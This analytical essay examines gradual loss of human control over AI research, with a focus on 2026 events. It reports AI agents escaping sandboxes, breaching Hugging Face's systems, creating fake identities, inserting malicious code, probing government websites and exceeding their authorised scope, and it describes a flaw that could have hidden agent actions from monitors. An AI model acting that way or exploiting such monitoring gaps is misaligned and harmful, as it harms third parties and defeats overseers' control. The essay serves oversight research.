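A dispute arose in November over whether "about twice" meant that Anthropic had reached its own threshold. The argument had been building since the spring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. METR objected to the small sample and coarse questions in a survey of how staff used the models. It also thought the company had overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it.

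Anthropic later gave METR 11 weeks inside the company, with access to internal test scores, information about model training, and interviews with staff. METR reported on 5 November that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the reason. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but cautioned that the figure was uncertain.

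METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's private version of the report was less definite than the public one. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

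Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. Based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The answer depends partly on what counts. If only the speed-up that AI causes matters, one simple method is to count 80% of the increase over the old rate:

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) = 1.72.$$

That is less than two. Using 2.8, the top of METR's interval, instead of 1.9 gives 2.44, which is well above two. The old rate is also a questionable baseline, because Anthropic's engineers were already using AI during the period it covers. A comparison with research done entirely without AI would probably give a higher figure.

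This matters for emergency measures in general, because an if-then commitment needs a moment when its condition is met. A test can show whether a model helped a novice make a weapon, though experts may argue about the details. But research speed rises gradually, and estimates of it have wide margins of error. A company that has reason to prefer an estimate below the limit can probably defend one for several months. This can happen without Anthropic acting in bad faith, and its private report openly discussed the possibility that it was over the limit.

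Outsiders cannot easily settle the question. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* in June that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development. Some of the clearest evidence came from models the company had not released. thezvi notes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

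METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy. His argument about other developers is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on the company and one reviewer to say whether the trigger has been met.

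Even if everyone agreed that the threshold had been crossed, the safeguards Rodriguez describes would do little to limit how much research is delegated to AI. They would protect the models from theft and extend monitoring. Those are sensible responses to the danger of runaway acceleration, and better monitoring would help people notice if agents began to misbehave. But Claude could go on to lead 40% or 60% of the research with every required safeguard in place.

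### Whether this is a fault

Defenders of the threshold could answer that it does what its designers built it to do, which is prevent severe harm, and METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. An alarm that went off whenever staff used AI more would have gone off at many software companies, and people would soon have learned to ignore it.

Anthropic disclosed the change itself. It published the index, said it would update the figures regularly and urged other developers to do the same. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, the company wants to minimise the gap between what AI laboratories know and what the public knows. A threshold and a published index together give people more information than a threshold alone.

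The strongest reply is that a person still supervises the work Claude leads. METR found that human researchers remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from them using AI as an assistant. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

It also matters which tasks make up the 26%. Epoch AI suggests classifying AI use in research by purpose, with separate categories for "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". A laboratory that has handed over most of its coding but still chooses its own experiments has kept the decisions that most affect the direction of its research. A single percentage for all research would not distinguish it from a laboratory that writes most of its own code but lets AI choose its experiments.

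The effectiveness of the supervision is harder to judge. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and an automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 over the month. A separate system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reached human reviewers.

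Business Today adds that the second system flags one or two transcripts per thousand. If so, it processes 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week, and the reviewers see about one in every one to two million. Researchers also watch the agents they direct, so this is far from the only human check. But software does the routine checking for most of what the agents do. No company could afford to have people read 50 million transcripts a week, and the system may well pick out the right 50, but people would have trouble noticing if it got worse at picking them.

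Anthropic's study of its own workforce gives mixed evidence on how far AI has taken over work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by August the agents that individual employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. But the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give an instruction, a decision or an approval. People were also putting more effort into supervision, as the share of interactive sessions used for setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

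A manager who sees agents waiting for four-fifths of the time also has a good reason to let them continue without asking for approval on small matters, and later on larger ones. Each change would save time, and none would look like a loss of control. The study does not show that Anthropic has done this. But the twofold threshold offers little protection against it, because removing one approval step would raise the overall speed only slightly.

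How easily people could take the work back from AI is a better guide to what is at stake. Anthropic is much better placed to do this than the benefits agency in the example. It could probably take its research back today, since it employs people who did the same work with much less help from AI two years ago. Its research would slow down, but nobody would go without rent money, whereas the agency's claimants would.

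Its position may be getting worse, however. Business Today reports that Anthropic's junior technical hiring fell from 27% to 9%, presumably as a share of all technical hires. Companies cut junior hiring for many reasons, but if the pattern lasts, fewer of the senior researchers of 2035 will ever have done the work without AI.

Going back to working without AI also appears to be getting harder. The 12-fold productivity gain that staff report is about twice what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from informal Slack polls and shouldn't be taken literally, and METR has warned that such self-reports are hard to calibrate. If they were accurate, people who lost their AI tools would have kept a sixth of their output then and would keep only a twelfth now. Still, a company whose competitors keep their AI would find it hard to give up even a small part of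 a gain like that.

On this evidence the threshold misses the handover, although no one has shown that the handover has made Anthropic lose control of its research. The two-times limit does not distinguish a laboratory whose staff could resume the work next week from one whose staff have forgotten how. Finding out which kind Anthropic is becoming requires looking at its hiring, what its people still decide, and how well they work without the AI.

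### Combined abilities and limits on authority

Another weakness of thresholds is that developers usually test abilities one at a time. A model could stay just below the limits for hacking, deception and working alone, and still be dangerous because it has some of each ability. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that because most studies measure isolated failures, nobody can tell whether the warning signs together mean that a system is close to escaping control.

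They propose a single score. It multiplies a model's scores for misaligned motive ($M$), harm-enabling capability ($C$) and evasion of monitoring ($E$):

$$\text{score} = M \times C \times E.$$

Because the three factors are multiplied, a model gets a high danger score only if all three are high. A capable model with bad motives scores low if it cannot get past its monitors, and so does one that could evade them but lacks bad motives. Huang and colleagues tested 13 models on 400 simulated cases, counting a failure when a model completed a harmful objective without a monitor noticing. A model's score correlated strongly with its average failure rate (0.84), but less strongly when they compared models scenario by scenario (0.57).

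The result is promising but preliminary. Thirteen models is a small sample, and some agreement was likely because the researchers built the test cases from the same traits that the score measures. They also found that capability alone didn't explain the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but Gemini failed more often, which suggests that a threshold based only on capability would have treated two rather different models alike.

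At the benefits agency, the combined score would do no better than a single threshold. The AI there always does what the agency wants, so $M$ and the product are both zero, even after the agency has handed over forty kinds of decision. Combining abilities can catch a dangerous AI sooner, but it does not help when a well-behaved AI takes on more and more of the work.

Limits on an AI's authority come closer to addressing slow loss of control than capability thresholds do. Stix and colleagues set capability thresholds aside in their playbook because researchers do not yet understand well enough how abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. They focus on where an organisation uses an AI, what tools and resources the AI can reach, and what it may do with them, all of which the organisation can decide for itself. They count AI research and development among the high-stakes settings,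 alongside critical infrastructure and the military. They want organisations to give each system only the permissions its task requires, and to weigh the benefits of any further permission against the loss of human oversight.

At Anthropic, this rule would apply when a manager lets agents skip an approval, and it would require someone to make a decision and give a reason. It could also fail the same way the benefits agency's alarm did, if managers approved forty modest permissions one at a time, each with a good reason.

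Toh and Jain propose an explicit trigger based on autonomy. Their scale starts with systems that only answer prompts. At level 3, a system works for long periods with delegated authority over actions in the outside world, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, create further agents or change its own deployment. Either level would push a system towards the strictest access controls, even if its abilities alone would not. This is closer to a limit on delegation than the acceleration and automation tests are. But the scale classifies one system at a time, so a company could give nearly all of its work to level-2 agents, with a person approving each plan at set checkpoints, without reaching the trigger.

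Anthropic's index comes closer to measuring the total, and it could become a cumulative trigger if someone chose a level. A trigger set at Claude leading 10% of the work would have gone off between March and August 2026, before the company and its reviewer began to disagree publicly about a factor of two. Anthropic left the choice of level open, saying it published the figures with a view to "giving society an opportunity to decide how to use this information".

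Choosing a limit would be difficult. The models that Anthropic wants to supervise also produce the ratings, so an outside body would have to check the ratings before anyone attached consequences to them. No one knows what share of the work is too much, either. A limit of 10% on writing experiment code would block useful work for little benefit, while a laboratory that let AI make 10% of its decisions about what to build next might have given up more control than it intended.

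## Pauses and warning shots: the AI incidents of 2026

People can argue for months about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but an accident is harder to dispute. Some people who worry about AI therefore hope for a warning shot frightening enough to make governments or companies slow down. In July 2026 they got something close to one when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Within three months, OpenAI had paused training twice and Anthropic had paused some of its training. Most of this work has since restarted, so we can check what the pauses changed.

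### Doubts about warning shots

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares used the COVID pandemic to argue that a warning shot probably wouldn't lead governments to restrain AI. In early 2021 he had advised people in the effective altruism movement to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He reasoned that if governments could not agree to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, just after a pandemic, they would hardly agree to restrain AI. By 2022 he thought the campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing", even though the virus research should have been far easier to stop. By his account, about half a dozen scientists were interested in that research, while AI has enormous commercial forces behind it and the case that it will lead to catastrophe is less clear.

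Soares had some sympathy for the reply that sensible advisers would be more senior by the next crisis. But he thought anyone relying on it had to explain why governments would listen to those advisers so much more in 2041 than in 2021.

Several readers replied that one pandemic is a small sample, and that governments did act after 9/11 and before the Y2K computer bug. Another suggested that a warning shot might persuade AI companies to slow down even if no law changed. The events of 2026 fit that suggestion best. They also fit Soares's view fairly well because, as a reader who defended him explained, he expected more from companies than from governments.

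One of the replies lists conditions that make governments respond, including that the harm arrives suddenly and that it could affect the decision-makers personally. Slow loss of control doesn't meet the first condition because it is gradual by definition.

The AI at the hypothetical benefits agency would also struggle to meet the standard in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, which requires an AI to show impressive technical ability and be clearly misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its makers did not want. The agency's AI does exactly what managers ask, so it could never provide a convincing warning. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* adds that several earlier warning shots came to nothing because even experts disagreed about what was happening. The agency's managers could likewise disagree for years about whether anything was wrong.

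### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's first pause

In July OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but they found a route to the internet. On 11 July they entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face cut off their access two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

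Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind it (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

OpenAI could have acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises a technical report in which OpenAI acknowledges that it missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. It took a break-in at another company to prompt a pause. This matters because a slow loss of control may produce only small signs.

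OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company first halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, then let them resume one at a time under new controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The disruption lasted longer because on 7 August the company determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical hacking abilities. Many Astra workloads then had to wait until they met stricter rules, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

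Smaller training runs continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI wrote those requirements itself and decided when it had met them. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

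The pause led to tighter isolation of research systems and much wider monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

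### Anthropic's pauses in spring and summer

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside evaluator's environment had internet access by mistake, although the models had been told it had none. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the institute found 19 such actions in total, two of them by an OpenAI model. The 19 actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

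On 14 August, Anthropic was still arguing that developers who followed the safeguards in its 186-page report would not need to pause their most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But it had already paused some of the work on its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, discloses that the company stopped outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones. For several weeks, it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which a model trains) while the others kept running.

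The hacking evaluations resumed once Anthropic had better sandboxes, a monitor that blocks escape attempts in real time, and agreed practices for outside testers. Most of the paused training had restarted by the end of August, although some environments still needed manual review. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. It has since acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic says its new tests include a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model will break the rules to finish it.

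Anthropic's earlier freeze is more relevant to slow loss of control because no accident triggered it. By spring 2026, the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them. Automated systems flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each flag, and flaws accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

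In April it therefore stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the review process and found problems in more than 10% of the environments, which had to be fixed before they were reinstated. Around the same time Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, because it judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old work.

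Of the 2026 pauses, this one probably came closest to addressing a slow problem. Many small additions had overwhelmed the reviewers, and the company stopped adding more until the reviewers could catch up. The benefits agency could have done the same by pausing the handover of further decisions until it had trained new assessors.

The freeze had weaknesses too. Anthropic had no fixed trigger for it, so it depended on managers noticing the strain and being willing to lose a month. The freeze also did not fully fix the human checks, since reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in training.

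### The September escape and OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its large run. The company had tested it for the behaviour behind the July break-in by giving models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. The tests were simulations without the safeguards that customers' models have, but the results suggest that work during the pause, or earlier alignment work, had helped.

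On 20 September a different research model escaped anyway. It found a gap in DNS filtering, which restricts the internet addresses a system can look up, and used it to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's kill switch also failed, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

The public heard about the resulting pause on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed a separate set of incidents. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that went beyond their instructions on federal websites during the summer. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys for accessing government data, though they gathered only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, they reposted public information elsewhere on the internet.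 OpenAI's incident report ties the pause to the escape, although the timing of the announcements made it easy to attribute the pause to the website incidents.

This time OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. Customers presumably kept the models they already had. The company said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which again left the decision with OpenAI. It expected to pause again as other problems emerged.

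OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, with internet access barred. Before the restart, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents got out of sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI says that it fixed these weaknesses and that it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

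Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI made this decision based on testing before customers had the model, which is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work.

Scrutiny of OpenAI continued after the restart. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a pilot review of the company's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then the company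 had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents.

In November OpenAI added Control Room, a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room fails, research models don't get permission to run. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job involving agents must now have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run.

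### Unauthorised action and everyday delegation

The companies responded to these incidents by broadening oversight considerably, rather than fixing one bug and carrying on. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the internal deployments and training runs it considered riskiest. By August, it was monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. METR has worked inside Anthropic, and outside reviewers have found flaws in OpenAI's systems that OpenAI might have missed or preferred not to publicise.

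But the new monitors look for particular kinds of behaviour. OpenAI lists unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Anthropic's real-time monitor looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If a manager tells an agent to take over a task that people used to do, the agent is authorised and the monitors don't flag it. None of the pauses limited how much work staff or customers could hand over to AI.

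The safety case comes closest to addressing slow loss of control. Someone has to justify each research job before it runs, and a reviewer could then ask which decisions people will still make and whether they could take the work back. Nothing in Raj's account suggests that reviewers have to ask this. They also approve jobs one at a time, so nobody has to look at all the jobs together, as was the case at the benefits agency.

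Meanwhile, people delegated more everyday work to AI, as Anthropic did in its own research. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra brought agents closer to doing complex professional work on their own. When its monitor pauses a task, some users may have to review the action before it continues, which returns that decision to a person. But the monitor pauses a task only when it suspects a problem, and OpenAI hopes future models will behave so well that it never has to.

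The companies also responded to the incidents by delegating more security work to AI. In August OpenAI wrote that it expects models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". Agents tested the new sandboxes in September, and software does most of the monitoring at both companies. An alternative is hard to see, because no human team could try thousands of escape routes in 11 days. Still, a company that relies more on AI for its security after each escape will find it harder to have people take that work back later.

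A training pause would hardly matter for an organisation like the benefits agency. Its AI would keep processing claims, because a pause in training does not turn off models already in use. Even if the two-week pause had stopped all new handovers, it would have delayed less than half a handover on average, since the agency makes ten a year. The agency would still have fallen to 30% of its original ability, but two weeks later.

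A pause of several years could make more difference, since it would delay the models able to do harder work and give organisations time to decide which work they wanted to keep. It could also give them time to hand more work to the models they already had. It is unclear which effect would be larger, and pauses of 11 days and two weeks are too short to show it.

Governments have so far given Soares little reason to change his mind in 2026. Members of Congress proposed kill switches, but Condon reports that President Trump, after agreeing with China's president to share information about AI dangers, said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

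### Whether repeated crises weaken prevention

Emergencies could worsen slow loss of control if they draw away the people who might have prevented it. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a "capacity cascade", in which each crisis takes up emergency funds and the time of investigators and analysts. People who study long-term risks leave because urgent work keeps interrupting them, or their managers reassign them. The institution becomes skilled at reacting to problems but loses the ability to prevent them. It then hands more decisions to AI, which further erodes the institution's skills.

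Sahoo models the decline with an equation. Let $C_t$ be people's capacity in year $t$ to contest and change what an AI recommends, and let $D_t$ be the share of decisions they have delegated. $U_t$ is 1 if their capacity goes unused that year and 0 if they use it. Then

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t).$$

Sahoo sets the loss from delegation, $\delta$, at 8% a year and the loss from disuse, $\alpha$, at 9%. An institution that delegated everything from the start and never used its own judgment would therefore lose 17% of its remaining capacity each year and have about 6% left after 15 years. In Sahoo's simulation, capacity takes 15 to 20 years to fall too low to recover. Combining better procedures for contesting AI decisions with rules that steer attention to important problems extends this to 25 to 35 years.

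The result depends on one author's simulation and the rates he chose. Sahoo tests values of $\delta$ from 3% to 15% and of $\alpha$ from 2% to 15%. In the simple case above, the lowest pair would leave 46% of capacity after 15 years, and the highest pair less than 1%. He takes his rates from research on organisations and skill loss, and says that historical data support the model. But one source he cites for the disuse rate is a paper on verbal short-term memory, which is very different from a ministry's expertise. The equation also has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can only stay the same or fall.

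Events at the AI companies only partly support Sahoo's account. After its crisis, OpenAI put more computing power into monitoring and moved safety research into the new secure environments first. Anthropic had already moved product engineers to security and some researchers to safeguards. These changes shifted resources towards prevention, the opposite of what Sahoo's account would predict.

However, they mostly funded work to prevent another escape. Neither company's post mentions anyone whose job is to track which decisions people still make. Sahoo's warning may therefore hold in a narrower form: a crisis strengthens efforts to prevent similar accidents but leaves slower problems without staff. He proposes a protected budget for long-term prevention that no emergency can draw on, although this would mean some waste when a crisis needs the money. Such a budget would be worth trying even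 if his dates are wrong.

### From a promise to pause to a slower pace

Anthropic once promised in its safety policy not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. This rule applied even if no accident had happened. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face break-in.

Anthropic had hoped that its example would lead other developers to make similar promises and governments to pass laws. According to gu-log's critical blog post *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026), OpenAI and Google published similar safety frameworks, but neither promised to stop training, and the American government pushed for less regulation. A company that stopped alone would have let rivals who had promised less take the lead. Anthropic replaced its promise with published safety goals, which it says are not commitments.

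The argument has some force, but it also shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise when keeping it seems likely to hurt its business. The pauses that followed don't fully support either view. OpenAI paused twice without ever having made such a promise, and Anthropic paused some of its training after withdrawing its own. But these were short pauses to repair particular faults, and neither company had to let a competitor pull far ahead.

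In September, attention turned to controlling the pace of AI development at all times. Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict, from pacing across the industry, which requires coordination between companies and governments that outsiders can verify. Some of its leaders and many of its employees signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for more of this coordination. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it.

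Pacing suits slow loss of control better than a pause does, because it can start before a disaster. An industry-wide limit would also reduce the competitive pressure that undid Anthropic's promise. But such a limit would be hard to agree on. Rivals that agree to slow down may breach competition law, which is presumably why Anthropic asks for a "lawful" mechanism. They would also need a shared measure of speed, and Anthropic and METR could not settle whether progress at one company had doubled.

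Even a well-enforced limit on developing new models would not stop other organisations from handing work to existing ones. The embedded evaluators could be more useful here, at least inside the AI companies. METR's interviews at Anthropic were a single review, but permanent evaluators could ask the same people every few months who is making the decisions and see whether the answers change.

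## Pivotal acts and the case for putting sudden takeover first

A pause protects people only while every developer who could build a dangerous AI observes it. Some researchers concluded years ago that persuasion would never achieve this and that somebody would have to stop the holdouts by other means. They call this a pivotal act. It is the most drastic of the emergency measures, and much of the reasoning behind it also supports the broader view that preventing a sudden AI takeover should come before preventing slow loss of control.

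### What makes an act pivotal

The idea of a pivotal act comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent advocate of the view that advanced AI could kill everyone. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a website he used to explain AI alignment, applies the term to actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". He deliberately made the definition strict, because researchers and funders can otherwise convince themselves that any respectable project helps to save the world.

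In one of the entry's examples, an AI with restricted abilities scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so each does about 27 years of thinking a day. Unlike curing cancer, this counts as a pivotal act because it would greatly improve the researchers' chances of making advanced AI safe, though they might still fail.

The entry also compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Most cards are harmless, but the aces are superintelligences. Red aces are good, black aces are catastrophic, and the game ends when the first ace is dealt. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

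Slow loss of control is made up of small changes, like the second card. Twenty events that each lowered the chance of a red ace by one percentage point would take it from 50% to 30%, and anyone who judged them individually would dismiss all twenty. The entry gives job losses among professional drivers as an example of something that doesn't matter on this scale. It warns against arguing that unemployment could slow growth, which could make countries more hostile, which could make an AI arms race harder to prevent. The warning is sensible, since almost anything can be linked to the end of the world this way. But a rule for ignoring small contributions will also miss a disaster made up of them, as the benefits agency's alarm did.

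### Why one developer might have to stop the others

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of the argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people can. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A sufficiently powerful AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, so its makers have to get it right on the "first critical try". They can learn from weaker systems, but some problems may first appear when the AI is already dangerous.
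2. The leading developer will soon have company. Two years after one developer can destroy the world, he expects five more to be able to.
3. If the largest developers all hold back, they only gain time. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so smaller and smaller groups become able to build the same thing.
4. Building a weak, safe AI doesn't help, because it can't stop anyone else from building a dangerous one.
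5. While only one or a few developers have AGI, somebody must therefore use it to prevent the rest from causing a catastrophe.

A little arithmetic shows why he puts so little faith in persuasion. Suppose six developers can each build AGI, and each has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%.$$

Persuading three of them to stop would cut this to 27%, which is a large improvement but still a terrible risk. With twenty developers, the risk would be 88%. The 10% is invented, and the calculation assumes that each developer succeeds or fails independently. If they all used the same safety methods, so that they all succeeded or all failed together, the risk would stay at 10% however many there were.

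Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to have an AI "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run AI models. He does not recommend this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of the power that a real pivotal act would need. He thinks an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to perform a pivotal act, because it could not stop every rival. He compares an AI that could perform one to a nuclear core, which melts down unless its designers have made sure that it won't.

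### Critch's objections

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch agrees that badly aligned AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets every project continue, one of them will probably build it. But he does not agree that the first company with safe AGI should therefore destroy its competitors' hardware.

He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI, and that it can show them to influential outsiders who had doubted such things were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. The argument for a pivotal act leaves out their help because it rests on the assumption that the company has to do everything itself.

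Critch also thinks that merely planning such an act does harm. The company would have to hire people who were comfortable treating the rest of the world as an adversary, and other institutions would stop cooperating with it. As it grew, its staff would start to suspect one another of disloyalty. Departing employees would tell competitors about the plan, and those competitors would fear for their property and perhaps their physical safety, and would race harder. If the company got AGI first, it would feel pressure to use it before anyone could shut it down or prepare a defence.

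He wants humanity to have ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses that don't require a nuclear weapon, but he doesn't want AGI companies to build them. His proposal is rather like a kill switch that works without the developer's cooperation. Two months later he wrote about a "pivotal process", in which many people and institutions share the work of making the world safer.

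Readers of Critch's post replied that supporters of pivotal acts had given up on outsiders rather than overlooked them. People who worry about AI can't hand the problem to the United Nations if they have no way to make it care. As one reader put it, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another suspected that most supporters would admit a pivotal act would probably fail, but thought regulation was even less likely to work. A third suggested treating the choice as a trade-off, in which a group with more political ability needs less technical ability, and vice versa.

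A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Pivotal acts means something specific* objects that the term "pivotal act" leads people to look for heroic actions, which is mostly not how people make complex systems safer.

The events of 2026 gave some support to both sides. After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress proposed laws and outside evaluators went into the AI companies, much as Critch had hoped. But none of this limited what the companies could build, which a supporter of pivotal acts would have predicted.

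### What a successful act would leave open

If a pivotal act stopped everyone from building a catastrophic AI for the next twenty years, whoever carried it out would have shown that they could interfere with any data centre on Earth. Giving one official a kill switch raises a similar worry about concentrated power, but that official would at least answer to a court and a legislature. The winner of an AGI race might answer to nobody. Yudkowsky's argument is about survival, so it doesn't address who should govern afterwards.

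To carry out a pivotal act, people would hand the most important decision they had ever made to an AI, all at once. They would need the AI because they couldn't work out how to stop every rival themselves, so they would have trouble checking its plan. They couldn't rehearse the plan either, since others would notice the first failed attempt. The benefits agency could at least have looked at the results of one handover before making the next.

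The effect on everyday delegation would depend on the act. Burning every GPU would end it overnight, because there would be no AI left to delegate to. Every hospital and bank that relied on AI as heavily as the benefits agency would face a backlog at the same time. If the act spared existing systems and only blocked more powerful ones, firms and ministries would still have the same reasons to hand over work. Someone would also have to stop people from making new chips or hiding old ones. If an AI did this policing, people might not dare to turn it off.

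The uploaded researchers are a better case because, with centuries to think, they could work on slow loss of control as well as on takeover. A pivotal act that gave people more time would help with both problems if they used it to work on both.

### Would an international halt avoid the problem?

Some people who once thought AI-enabled pivotal acts were the best hope now prefer international agreements to ban dangerous AI, along with research that might one day make people fit to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares have both campaigned for such a halt. This change is smaller than it seems, because Yudkowsky had already allowed for a halt in 2022, when he wrote that restraint would only delay disaster unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

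A treaty would avoid the worst features of a pivotal act, because no AI would have to carry it out and many governments would share the power to enforce it. Those governments would still need a lot of power. Arbital lists a unified world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline pivotal case, and a serious halt might need monitoring on that scale.

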